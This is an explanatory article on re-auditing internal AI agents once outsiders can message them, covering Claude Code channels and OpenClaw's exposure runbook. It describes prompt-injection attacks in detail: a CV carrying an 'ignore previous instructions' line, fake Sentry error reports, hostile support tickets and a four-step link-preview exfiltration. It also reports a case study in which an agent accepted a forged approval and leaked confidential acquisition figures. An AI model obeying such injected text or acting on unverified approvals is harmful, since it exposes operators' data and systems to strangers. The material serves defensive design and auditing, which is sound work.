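# Re-auditing an internal AI agent when outsiders gain a way to message it

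## What changes when outsiders can write to an internal agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model selects actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and other software carries them out. Many organisations build agents for internal use only. Before such an agent is deployed, someone, usually a security team, reviews what it can access and who can give it instructions, and approves it on that basis. If the organisation later lets customers, strangers or outside systems send the agent text, the facts behind the approval may no longer hold, even if the model, tools and written instructions are unchanged. A re-audit checks those facts again after the system or its surroundings change.

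A release assistant at a small software company might read the code repository and the incident notes, which are engineers' records of bugs and outages. It might also post to the staff chat and run commands on a build machine, which turns source code into the version customers install. When an engineer types "prepare Friday's release and tell everyone what changed", the assistant runs the tests, builds the package and posts a summary. For this it needs a repository token, an account on the build machine and a chat account. Those credentials and its tool permissions are its delegated authority, which it uses on its operator's behalf.

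The operator is the person or mutually trusting team that configures an agent and was its only source of instructions when it was approved. Here the whole staff counts as the operator, since any engineer could log in to the build machine without the assistant's help. A non-operator is anyone else whose text can reach the agent, such as a customer, a stranger, a supplier or another agent. A trust boundary separates parties who may rely on each other from parties the system must check. An external input channel is any route by which non-operator text enters the agent's context (the text the model works from).

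The approval of the release assistant rests on six assumptions, most of which nobody wrote down:

- Everyone who sends it a message is on the staff.
- The text it reads is honest.
- Anyone who can message it may use all of its tools.
- An approval, such as "yes, ship it", comes from the operator.
- One memory shared by all users harms nobody.
- Use stays within the volume that the staff generates.

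While these hold, the design is reasonable. An engineer who talks the assistant into deleting a build gains nothing, because that engineer could have deleted it by hand. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, rank the parties involved in an agent's work in layers, with the human who requests a task at the top and the organisation that configures the agent below. In the release assistant, the same people fill both layers, but once outsiders can message it, the person requesting a task may not be one of the people who configure it.

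### Why a model confuses text with orders

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. An attacker can inject prompts directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by leaving text somewhere the agent will read it. An indirect attacker may have no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

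In SQL injection, the older attack in his title, text from a web form runs as a database command. A parameterised query prevents this by giving the database the command and the user's text separately, so that the text can never run as a command. A language model has no separate input for untrusted text. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and every document as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and predicts the next one.

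Developers label each part of the sequence as system instructions, user message or tool output, and train models to give some labels priority over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to text written in the style of a user's message but labelled as tool output, as a web page or an incident note would be. In three of the models, the probe still rated the text as a user's with a probability between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest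 and 70% where it was highest. Probes need access to a model's activations, so for closed commercial models the evidence for this explanation comes from how they behave under attack.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that in everyday practice, delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary". *SecPO* (2026) is one of several defences that fine-tune models on simulated injections to follow only the trusted part of the input. Its threat model assumes that outside text cannot leave its labelled slot, but that attackers can still imitate the markers well enough to trick the model. Newer models refuse most crude attempts, which lowers the risk but does not create a hard boundary.

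Whether a sentence is an attack at all depends on who wrote it. "Delete file 13" is housekeeping from one person and sabotage from another. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define an action as secure or insecure only relative to a context,

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G),

where p is the user's request, Tr the record of actions and results so far, M the agent's memory, E the state of the systems around it, S_auth the set of authenticated sources and G a graph of which source may access or influence which other. The model is not one of the six terms. A company that opens a channel can leave the model alone and still change G, which now contains sources with few permissions or none, and often S_auth as well. Tests from before the change describe a context that no longer exists.

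### The confused deputy

The damage an injection can do depends on the authority of the program that obeys it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its home directory, so they gave it permission to write to the files there, which included the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing records.

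The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. He also noted that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. An agent's approval can stop being valid in a similar way, though the change is different. The Tymshare program gained authority while its callers stayed the same, whereas the release assistant keeps the same authority but gains new callers.

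Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and one from the customer to write the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. This works because the compiler's code writes the two files in separate places. A language model composes each tool call from everything in its context, and an ordinary call doesn't record whose words led to it. Siu and colleagues list this attribution as one of the functions a complete security check needs, but concede that a perfect implementation may not exist. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for that reason and advises designers to limit the damage with controls outside the model. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison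 and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, the release assistant would lose access to the build machine as soon as it opened a stranger's bug report.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so models rarely do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example that involves no outsider. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent with broad write access to company devices to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow both. So even within a large staff, it can be false that everyone who can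 message an agent is authorized to use its tools. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at start-up and relying on a stale "allow" afterwards.

### What each new channel breaks

A webhook is a web address where another system posts events, which then go to the agent. Suppose the company connects its bug tracker so that every new report starts the release assistant on a diagnosis. Anyone who fills in the public bug form can now write text that the agent reads, though the change looks internal because the sender is a machine with a valid key and the company owns the tracker. *Prompt injection*, from the documentation for OpenClaw, an agent program that people reach through chat apps, classes webhook contents as untrusted "even when delivery comes from systems you control". The assumption of honest text no longer holds, and neither does the assumption about tools, because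 a stranger's report now starts work on the build machine. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 attack scenarios for ten open-source agent applications, includes forged events aimed at an agent that runs computer clusters. That agent has to use event messages for diagnosis without taking them as permission to change anyone's access rights.

Outsiders can also flood the agent with reports, because a public form accepts them as fast as a script can submit them. Each report uses model calls and build time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list among the risks of agent systems "sponge" attacks, which deliberately use up computing power, memory or paid calls to other services.

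A chat bridge, software that carries messages between a service such as Slack or Discord and the agent, lets outsiders argue with the agent. A *GreyZone* case study shows how this can weaken the assumption about approvals. In Clawith, a workplace platform, an agent named Morty served a group chat while a second agent, Meeseeks, held a management-only memo about an acquisition. An automated attack tool, posting as an ordinary group member, asked Morty for the memo's figures. Morty refused and asked for clearance. In its fourth message, the tool supplied a quotation in which a project lead supposedly approved the request on Slack, and Morty accepted it without checking it. After the fifth message, Morty asked Meeseeks for the figures without saying who wanted them, then posted them to the group.

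This was a single run with one model, GLM-4.7, so it doesn't show how often the same result would occur. In the companion case, a coding agent called Letta Code, running on a different model, kept a secret key out of all ten of its replies in an issue thread. Even so, Zhou and colleagues observe that an error code in one reply gave the attacker a pretext for a more specific request.

The Clawith figures left through the same chat that had carried the request in. An exfiltration route is any way that data the agent can read may leave the system, and a chat bridge always adds one. The release assistant can leak data this way without an attacker. It already posts summaries of code changes and incidents to the staff chat, so if a partner firm joins that channel, the partner will receive the next summary. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a security vendor's guide,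 lists Slack channels shared with other organisations among the sources of untrusted text, so one such channel can both bring in untrusted text and let data out.

With multi-tenant access, one deployment serves several customers or groups that must not see or affect each other's data. Suppose two clients may now ask the release assistant about their own custom builds. Both log in, so the company knows who they are. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes a party's identity, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take a given action. The release assistant never needed authorisation because every engineer was entitled to everything. The joint agency guidance describes the same gap in a calendar bot that can read all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's.

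Shared memory is harmless among colleagues but does the most damage here. Suppose one client mentions an unannounced security flaw while asking for a fix, and the assistant saves the detail. When the other client asks why the release is late, a truthful, helpful answer discloses the flaw, even though nobody has injected anything. Approvals also change meaning, since each client can properly approve only its own release. The volume assumption becomes a question of fairness, because one client's builds can occupy the machine that the other is paying for.

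### New senders and relayed content

A sender check, the obvious response to a new channel, is ordinary code that tests who sent a message before the model receives it. It can block a stranger on the chat bridge, but not a stranger's text that a trusted person passes on. If an engineer pastes a customer's email into the staff chat and asks the release assistant to reproduce the bug, the check correctly identifies the sender as an engineer, and the model receives the customer's text. The bug tracker's webhook has the same problem, because its key is valid but the author of the text is unknown. OpenClaw's documentation describes the risk: "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." This risk exists even for a bot that only its owner can message.

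PromptArmor describes an agent with access to two common business tools. It can read a company's internal knowledge base, and it can read and answer customer support tickets. A customer files a ticket containing a prompt injection, which makes the agent look up a confidential article and post it as the reply. A check that admits only registered customers would let this ticket through.

Relayed content also casts doubt on the original approval. From the day it went into service, the release assistant read the repository's descriptions of proposed changes, review comments and README files, some of which may have come from outside contributors. If any did, the assumption that this text was honest was already false before anyone connected a webhook, and a re-audit limited to the new channel will miss the problem.

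### An old channel with a new agent behind it

The public channel can also exist before the agent does. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Each project has a key, the DSN, which tells the software where to send its reports, and on a website any visitor can find it. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the key as safe to keep public because it only allows people to submit new events, not read anything. Sentry's support article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that it is not, because a stranger who has the key can send error events to the project but cannot read, modify or delete data.

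That reasoning is sound when only developers read the reports, because a false one just wastes some of their time. Then developers began asking coding agents to fix the errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack disclosed by the security firm Tenet Security. The attacker uses the public key to send a fake error report that contains instructions for the agent. When a developer asks the agent to fix the error, the agent runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or breach the target. The key still permits only what Sentry's documentation describes, and the developer who gives the order is a legitimate user, so a sender check would find nothing wrong.

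## Claude Code channels: webhooks and chat messages sent into a developer's session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as a private agent and later gained outside input, whereas in the Sentry case an agent was added to an existing public input. A developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, and it reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the same machine, asking permission for many of these actions. In a session used this way, the instructions come from the person at the keyboard. In March 2026 Anthropic added channels, which let chat apps and other systems push messages into a session that is already open. The release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.80*, list channels as a research preview, and Anthropic still labeled them that way in November.

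A channel is a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The model requests data from an ordinary MCP server when a task needs it, but a channel server can send text at any time and start the model working. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent*, the preview began with Telegram and Discord and let developers build their own channels. Anthropic has since added iMessage.

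### From an HTTP request to the model's context

Anthropic's *Channels reference* includes a small webhook receiver. An event passes through it like this:

1. Claude Code starts the channel server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output.
2. The server listens on port 8788, and a build system sends it an HTTP POST request reporting a failed build.
3. The server copies the body of the request into a notification and adds details such as the request's path.
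4. Claude Code wraps the text in a tag that names the channel, and puts it in the model's context.
5. Claude starts work, which may mean reading files or running commands.

A Telegram message takes the same route from the third step on. The Telegram plugin repeatedly checks Telegram's servers for new messages, so the developer's machine needs no public address. Claude answers with a reply tool, which posts to the chat. A developer watching the terminal sees the incoming message and a confirmation that a reply was sent, but not the reply's text.

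The tag is the kind of label that Ye and colleagues tested, so it isn't a hard boundary. Claude Code also queues events that arrive while the model is busy and delivers them together on the next turn, so the model can receive a stranger's text along with a colleague's request.

### Why the sample listens only on the local machine

The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Channels reference* includes the receiver's full code. The receiver listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The simplest version has no sender check, so it relies on this address alone to keep strangers out. Other local programs can still post to it, and a web page the developer has open might be able to as well, depending on the browser's protections.

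A build service that runs elsewhere can't reach 127.0.0.1 either. To receive its events, the developer has to listen on a public address or run a tunnel, a program that forwards outside requests to the local port. A tunnel doesn't change the channel's code, so a reviewer who reads only that code will see 127.0.0.1 and wrongly conclude that the channel is private.

A longer version of the sample has a weak sender check. It accepts any request whose X-Sender header is "dev", and whoever sends the request writes that header. Anthropic notes in the code that this is for the local walkthrough and that a real bridge would check the chat platform's user ID. On a public address, anyone who had read the documentation could pass the check. The sample also has an events page that streams Claude's replies and permission prompts, and the code serves that page before it reaches the sender check. Making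 the address public would therefore let outsiders read Claude's replies and permission prompts as well as send it messages.

### The sender check and the group chat

For any channel that listens to a chat platform or a public endpoint, Anthropic tells developers to compare the sender with an allowlist, a list of permitted senders, before passing anything on. In outline, the code is:

```
if (!allowed.has(message.from.id)) return   // unknown sender: stop
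await forwardToClaude(message.text)
```

The order matters because the check only compares an ID with a list, so no wording in the message can affect the result. If the model had to decide whether the sender was genuine, it would first have to read the message, which could contain an argument for trusting the sender.

The check must verify who wrote the message, not which chat room it came from. Suppose Ana runs a session on her laptop and adds her bot to a Telegram group that includes Ben, a contractor. Ana's user ID is 111, Ben's is 222, and the group's chat ID is −900.

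| Message in the group | Sender ID | Room ID | Allowlist holds Ana's ID (111) | Allowlist holds the group's ID (−900) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: "Run the tests" | 111 | −900 | Reaches Claude | Reaches Claude |
| Ben: "Post the deployment settings here" | 222 | −900 | Dropped | Reaches Claude |

Developers can easily miss the mistake of checking the room's ID instead of the sender's. In a private Telegram chat the two IDs are the same, so the check works properly until someone adds the bot to a group. After that, anyone who can add members to the group can also let them message the agent. OpenClaw lets an owner admit a group but accept messages there only from listed users. The check should use the account ID assigned by the platform rather than the display name, which senders can usually choose.

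### Pairing

The allowlist starts empty, and few people know their own Telegram ID. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes how pairing fills it. The developer sends the bot a message, and the bot replies with a code. When the developer enters the code in the Claude Code session, the plugin adds the sending account's ID to the allowlist. Because entering the code requires access to the terminal, pairing links the account to someone who already controls the session, but it can't detect if a thief later takes over the account or the phone.

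Anthropic then has the developer switch the plugin from pairing to allowlist mode. A guide on DEV Community explains that otherwise strangers who message the bot would keep getting six-character pairing codes. A code does nothing until someone enters it in the session, so an attacker would have to persuade the developer or Claude to enter it. The Discord plugin comes with written instructions for managing access, reposted as *Claude-plugins-official access*, which tell Claude to refuse any pairing or allowlist change requested through a channel message. These instructions are sound, but they are weaker than the sender check because they only work if Claude follows them. The plugins also keep the allowlist in a file on the machine where Claude edits files, so Claude Code's permission rules have to protect that file too.

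iMessage works differently. The plugin reads the Mac's message database, lets the owner's messages to themselves through without pairing, and adds other contacts by phone number or email address. To read the database it needs Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that the developer typically grants to the terminal application. Commands that Claude runs from that terminal may then be able to read files that macOS previously protected. In this case, adding a channel can increase the agent's delegated authority as well as the number of people who can write to it.

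### Answering permission prompts from the chat app

A developer away from the keyboard can't answer a permission prompt, and the session stops until someone does. Anthropic added permission relay one version after it introduced channels (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81*). When Claude wants to use a tool that needs approval, Claude Code opens the usual dialog in the terminal and also sends the channel server the tool's name, a description, a preview of the arguments and a request ID. The server posts these to the chat. The developer replies with "yes" or "no" followed by the ID, and the server converts the reply to an allow or deny verdict. Claude Code applies the verdict only if the ID matches an open request. The first answer to arrive counts, whether from the chat or the terminal, and it covers only that tool call.

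Ordinary code matches the reply to the request, and the verdict never passes through the model. A message such as "the project lead has approved this" reaches Claude only as chat text. In the Clawith case, the agent Morty had to judge whether a quoted approval was real, and accepted a false one. Anthropic (2026) reported a related fix in the Claude Code changelog in July 2026. Notifications from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that Claude does not act on made-up approvals in its own transcript.

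The request ID matches an answer to a prompt, but it doesn't authenticate the person answering. It has five letters from an alphabet without "l", which gives 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possibilities. That is enough to stop blind guessing if the server limits attempts, but anyone who can see the prompt can copy the ID. If Ana's bridge checks the room instead of the sender, Ben can ask for a command, read the ID when the prompt appears in the group, and approve his own request. If the sample webhook is on a public address, a stranger could do the same by reading the ID on the events page and posting a verdict with the "dev" header. So Anthropic tells developers to turn on relay only if the channel authenticates its senders.

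Even with a correct sender check, everyone on the allowlist can both give instructions and approve tool use, so Anthropic advises listing only people trusted with that authority. A team that wants a customer to be able to ask questions but not approve commands can write its own channel server. The server turns replies into approvals or denials, so it can be written to accept them only from senders on a second, shorter list.

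Anthropic has changed several details of relay since May. Before version 2.1.211, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026) dates to 15 July, the preview of the arguments stopped after about 200 characters. A command could start with a harmless test run and end by uploading a file, and someone approving it by phone might see only the test run. Claude Code now relays up to 3,500 characters in full, and for longer text it shows the beginning and end with a count of what it left out. It also neutralises invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, since both can disguise a command.

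Version 2.1.234, which Ishikawa (2026) dates to 17 August in *Claude Code v2.1.234 Major Updates*, sends permission requests only to servers that the session has registered as channels. It also masks recognisable credentials in the preview but leaves commands, file paths and destinations visible. Ishikawa writes that large key blocks stay fully masked, but Anthropic warns that a private-key block reaches the channel server unmasked. The safer assumption is Anthropic's, because the preview ends up in a third party's chat service.

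According to the current reference, if two prompts in a session get the same ID, Claude Code ignores every channel verdict with that ID, so an old "yes" can't approve a new command. In a session with 100 prompts, the chance of any repeat is about one in 2,000.

Relay can help only when Claude Code asks for permission. In Anthropic's walkthrough, Claude lists the files in a directory without a prompt because listing is read-only. The first prompt appears when it tries to send the answer through the reply tool, and that prompt is the last check before the data leaves. A developer who tires of approving every chat message can remove this check by setting the reply tool to "always allow". In auto mode, a classifier model judges each action instead of the developer, and a flag in Claude Code skips most prompts. Developers who want an agent to work unattended have the most reason to use these settings.

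### The organisation's switch

Administrators can turn channels on or off with channelsEnabled, a managed setting that users can't override. Its default varies by account.

| Account | Channels by default |
| --- | --- |
| claude.ai Team or Enterprise | Off until an Owner turns them on |
| Anthropic Console (API key), no managed settings | On |
| Anthropic Console, with managed settings | Off until an administrator turns them on |
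| Pro, Max or Ultra, without an organisation | On |

Even where the default is "on", a developer has to name each channel when starting a session. A second setting, allowedChannelPlugins, replaces Anthropic's list of approved plugins with the organisation's own. Developers can bypass either list with a flag meant for testing, so an empty list doesn't block everything. The main switch blocks test channels too, but it stops only incoming messages. The MCP server still connects and its tools still work, so an agent may still be able to send data out through the channel.

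The switch could at first be bypassed in Team and Enterprise organisations with no other managed settings, according to the notes for version 2.1.81, which list a fix. Channels have also become available to more people by default. At launch they required a claude.ai login, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.128* (2026) dates support for Console API keys to 4 May. A company that used Console keys without managed settings could have approved Claude Code in April, when none of those keys could open a channel. The May update would then have let every developer open one without any decision by the company. A re-audit triggered only by internal change requests would miss this.

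### What a signed webhook proves

The sender check for a chat bridge relies on the chat platform to identify the account. A public webhook needs a different proof of identity, and services commonly provide one by signing their requests. The service and the receiver share a secret key K. For an event with body b sent at time t, the service computes

s = HMAC-SHA256(K, t ‖ "." ‖ b),

where ‖ joins pieces of text. HMAC is a function that turns a message and a key into a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The service sends t, b and s. The receiver computes the code again from the exact bytes it received and rejects the request if the result differs from s.

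A correct signature alone doesn't stop a replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine request and sends it again. The receiver should therefore also reject requests with old timestamps, often those more than five minutes old, and store the IDs of recent events so that it can reject repeats. Suppose an attacker captures a deployment event at 10:00. If they resend it at 10:20, the receiver rejects it as too old, and if they change the timestamp, the signature no longer matches. If they resend it at 10:02, the receiver rejects it as a repeat, provided the signature also covers the ID so that the attacker can't change it. All of these checks should run before the call that passes the event to Claude, as the chat bridge's allowlist check does.

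A valid signature shows that someone with the key sent the text recently, but it doesn't show who wrote it, as with the bug tracker's webhook. Suppose a stranger proposes a change to a public code repository and puts instructions for an AI agent in the title. The build fails, and the build service includes the title in its alert and signs the alert correctly. Ana's chat bridge has the same gap if she forwards a hostile document, much as the engineer pasted in a customer's email. The signature also depends on the key staying secret. If Claude can read the file that holds the key, an attacker could use an injection to get Claude to reveal it, then sign their own events.

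A channel server can reduce this risk by forwarding less. Anthropic's sample server forwards the whole body of each request. For a build alert, a server could send just the build number and a status from a fixed list, leaving out titles and messages that strangers can write. Claude will probably still need to open the build log to find the fault, though, and the log may contain the same text. Claude Code is stricter with messages from one session to another, which Anthropic says it can hold until the user approves them. Text from an allowed channel sender goes straight into the session. If the model follows hostile instructions in that text, only the permission rules and the limits on the session's credentials can contain the damage. A session that receives build alerts should therefore not have the credentials for deploying to customers.

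## OpenClaw: a trust model built for one operator, and its checklist for wider access

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers and message through chat apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw in the last week of January 2026. Unlike Claude Code, OpenClaw is normally used through chat and keeps running when nobody is at the keyboard.

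Its central program, the gateway, receives messages from all connected apps. It checks each sender, picks the conversation (or session) the message belongs to, and passes the text to an agent. The agent can run shell commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages to other people. The gateway also serves a control panel that the owner opens in a browser.

### One trust boundary per gateway

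In May 2026, OpenClaw's security documentation assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model", with one user or trust boundary per gateway. By September, its *Security trust model* supported "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". This change is smaller than it looks, because the May edition already accepted an agent shared by one company team, as long as the agent ran on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and did only company business.

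Neither edition supports sharing one gateway among people who don't trust each other. The September edition prescribes one isolated "cell" per tenant, each with its own gateway, for anyone hosting several customers or organisations. It also describes named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but classifies them as guardrails for collaboration that don't isolate tenants.

The limit exists because everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its delegated authority. Suppose Ana's agent can read her email and run commands on her laptop, and she lets Ben, the contractor, message it too. The gateway can confirm that a message is from Ben and keep his conversation separate from hers. But the agent only has access to Ana's email account and laptop, so it uses them for Ben's requests too.

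A session key doesn't change this. The key identifies which conversation a message belongs to, and OpenClaw calls it "a routing selector, not an authorization token". GitLab's list of OpenClaw security advisories includes a flaw in which the gateway accepted session keys supplied with incoming webhook events, so anyone with the webhook token could send a message into any session they chose. For example, a build service that needed the token only to report failures could have written into the owner's private conversation.

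According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway's shared access token gives any program that uses it to send chat requests over HTTP full operator rights, even if the program requests narrower ones. If a company gives a supplier this token so that the supplier's software can ask the agent questions, the supplier also gets those rights.

### Identity, then scope, then the model

OpenClaw's developers put their defences in a fixed order. The operator first decides who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and which tools it can use. Ordinary code enforces these two decisions, as it does in Claude Code's sender check. The model comes last, and the operator should assume that someone will manipulate it and should limit the damage in advance. The developers describe most failures as simple ones in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

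OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* turns this order into a checklist for operators about to give more people or machines access to the gateway. It begins with a choice of five network routes. The narrowest keeps the gateway on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, and lets the owner in through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login on that machine. The widest puts the gateway on the public internet behind a proxy that authenticates users, and the runbook reserves this option for rare, high-risk deployments.

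The operator has to use the message policy to control who can message the bot, because the network route doesn't determine this. OpenClaw's default Telegram connection doesn't use an incoming webhook, so a gateway that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can still receive a stranger's Telegram message.

### The runbook, step by step

The operator starts with an inventory of the machine and user account that the gateway runs under, how callers authenticate, and every enabled channel, noting whether each accepts direct messages, groups or webhooks. For each agent that outsiders can reach, the inventory also lists the tools, sandbox settings and external credentials. The operator can use it to check the assumption that everyone who can send a message is on the staff. If that assumption is wrong, the operator can see what is exposed by tracing, for example, a Slack channel to an agent and the password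 that the agent holds.

The operator next runs a baseline audit, before widening access. The command "openclaw security audit" checks the configuration for dangerous combinations, and its "--deep" option also tries to connect to the running gateway. The audit tests whether the settings still match the approved ones. OpenClaw ranks open channels whose agents have tools first, followed by public network exposure and remote control of a browser, and ranks the choice of model last. An automatic fix can close open groups and tighten file permissions, but it can't check whether the people on an allowlist trust each other.

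The runbook then gives minimum safe settings for an exposed gateway:

| Setting | Effect | Assumption it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loopback address and a long random token | Only programs on the same machine can connect, and they need the token | Only the operator can reach the gateway |
| Separate session for each sender on each channel | Ben's direct messages stay out of Ana's conversation | One shared memory harms nobody |
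| Sandbox for every session except the main one | Tools in those sessions run in an isolated environment | Any request may run directly on the operator's machine |
| Messaging tools only, with command execution denied | The agent can converse but can't run commands | Anyone who can message the agent may use all its tools |

The second and third settings depend on each other. Unless the operator or the setup program changes it, OpenClaw puts everyone's direct messages into the main session, so the owner can continue the same conversation on another device. The sandbox setting exempts the main session, so an operator who turned on the sandbox without separating the messages would still be running Ben's requests outside it.

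Separate sessions also give less privacy than readers might infer from the table. By default, any agent outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw describes settings that restrict this access, but the runbook's minimum configuration doesn't include them.

The runbook's message and group policy covers who may write to the agent. It recommends pairing, which works much as it does in Claude Code, or a strict allowlist, and warns against combining broad tools with a wildcard that admits everyone. In groups, the bot should respond only when someone mentions it, and a shared channel should connect to an agent that has no personal credentials. Pairing only lets a sender start the agent; it doesn't give that sender separate permissions on the machine.

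The policy also doesn't filter relayed text. An allowlist controls who can start the agent, while a separate setting, contextVisibility, controls which quoted replies and earlier messages the model receives with the request. By default, it includes all of them. If Ana is on the allowlist and replies to a stranger's post with "can you look into this?", the model receives the stranger's post along with her request. Operators can restrict this extra text to allowlisted senders, with or without an exception for one quoted message. OpenClaw treats the default as a hardening issue, not a failure of the sender check.

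In the tool review, the operator confirms which sessions run in the sandbox and which run directly on the machine, and denies command execution or requires approval for it. This tests two assumptions made when the release assistant was approved: that anyone who can message the agent may use all its tools, and that command approvals come from the operator. The runbook advises against giving agents on open channels a browser, the scheduler or the tool that changes the gateway's own settings. A scheduled job can keep running after the conversation that created it ends. If the senders aren't fully trusted, the runbook requires separate deployments, because prompts and session labels can't isolate them.

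After each change, the operator repeats the deep audit and tests the system. Authorised connections should succeed and unauthorised ones should fail. Messages should reach only the intended agent, powerful tools should ask for approval or refuse, and logs shouldn't show secrets. These checks test the assumption that controls work as configured, but none of them has an authorised sender forward hostile text. An operator could therefore complete them all without testing the assumption that text can be trusted. The runbook also gives little attention to volume, requiring rate limits only for gateways on the public internet.

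The checklist ends with a rollback plan, which the operator should test before needing it to confirm that the company can undo the change. The operator returns the gateway to loopback, disables direct messages, denies command execution and stops any public forwarding. Because the agent may already have revealed a password, the operator also replaces the gateway's tokens and the credentials of the connected services, then reviews tool calls and configuration changes. The sample rollback settings disable direct messages in WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack but don't change the group policy, so an operator whose bot is in a group chat has to close that channel separately.

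### One control at a time

The runbook tells operators to widen one control at a time. They should add an allowlist for a channel before enabling tools that can write, and set up the authenticating proxy before accepting remote traffic to the control panel. If Ana enabled file editing first and added the allowlist an hour later, anyone in the channel could edit her files during that hour, even though the final configuration would be safe.

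Making changes one at a time also makes failures easier to explain. Suppose Ana opens a group chat, changes the proxy and enables the browser tool together, and then a test message from an unlisted account reaches the agent. The group policy or the proxy could be at fault, and the agent may already have used the browser to act on the message. The runbook therefore says not to make the next change "until the current one is understood". Following this rule takes time, so an operator under pressure to launch may be tempted to skip it. *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment that let non-owners message OpenClaw agents, deliberately set aside the one-boundary limit.

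### Link previews as an exfiltration route

Under the minimum settings, the agent can still send messages. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with the message tool can, by default, write to other conversations and other chat services. An agent that can't run commands could therefore still send a file's contents to the wrong person.

It may not even need a recipient. When a message contains a link, Slack and many other chat apps fetch the linked page to show a preview. In 2024 Johann Rehberger described how an attacker can use this, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*:

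1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page that the agent will read.
2. The instructions tell the agent to post a link to the attacker's site, with text from the conversation added to the end of the address.
3. Slack requests that address to build the preview.
4. The attacker reads the text in the site's log.

Nobody has to click the link, and the attacker doesn't have to be in the chat. The request comes from Slack's servers, so a firewall on the agent's machine that blocks unknown sites wouldn't stop it.

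PromptArmor later applied the idea to agents in several chat apps, and its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw was exposed with its default Telegram settings. The firm set up a test site that recorded preview requests and let people report which agent and app had produced them. One published log contains a name and an API key, a secret that gives a program access to a service. The test shows that the route works once an agent has followed the injected instructions, but it doesn't measure how often agents follow them.

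The fix is to turn off link previews in the chat connection. OpenClaw users can do this for Telegram, and a Slack app can do it for each message it posts. A person can still click the link, so this removes only the automatic request. The runbook doesn't mention previews, so an operator who follows it exactly could miss them.

### When the controls themselves failed

OpenClaw's advice depends on the gateway identifying senders correctly, and several advisories concern failures to do so. One such failure affected companies that connected more than one Google Chat account to the same web path. Google Chat signs its events, and the gateway checked each event against the accounts on that path. The check established that an event was genuine but not which account it belonged to, so if it succeeded for more than one account, the gateway could use the first match. A message meant for one account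 could then run under another account's policy and enter its context. For example, if a company used one account for customers and another for staff, a customer's message could reach the staff agent without the customer forging anything.

GitLab also lists a flaw in Telegram's webhook mode, which is off by default. If the operator hadn't set a webhook secret, an attacker who could reach the webhook address could send a fake Telegram event with any sender ID, including one from the allowlist. In a third case, the plugin for BlueBubbles, software that connects iMessage to other programs, treated any request from the loopback address as authenticated. When a proxy runs on the same machine, requests from the internet also arrive from that address, so outsiders could bypass the password.

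Another flaw let a client that had permission to send messages, but not to approve commands, approve a waiting command by typing "/approve" in the chat. The gateway enforced the restriction on direct calls, but the chat command went through an internal client with more privileges. The Tymshare compiler had the same kind of flaw, because it used its own privileges to write debugging output to a file the user named.

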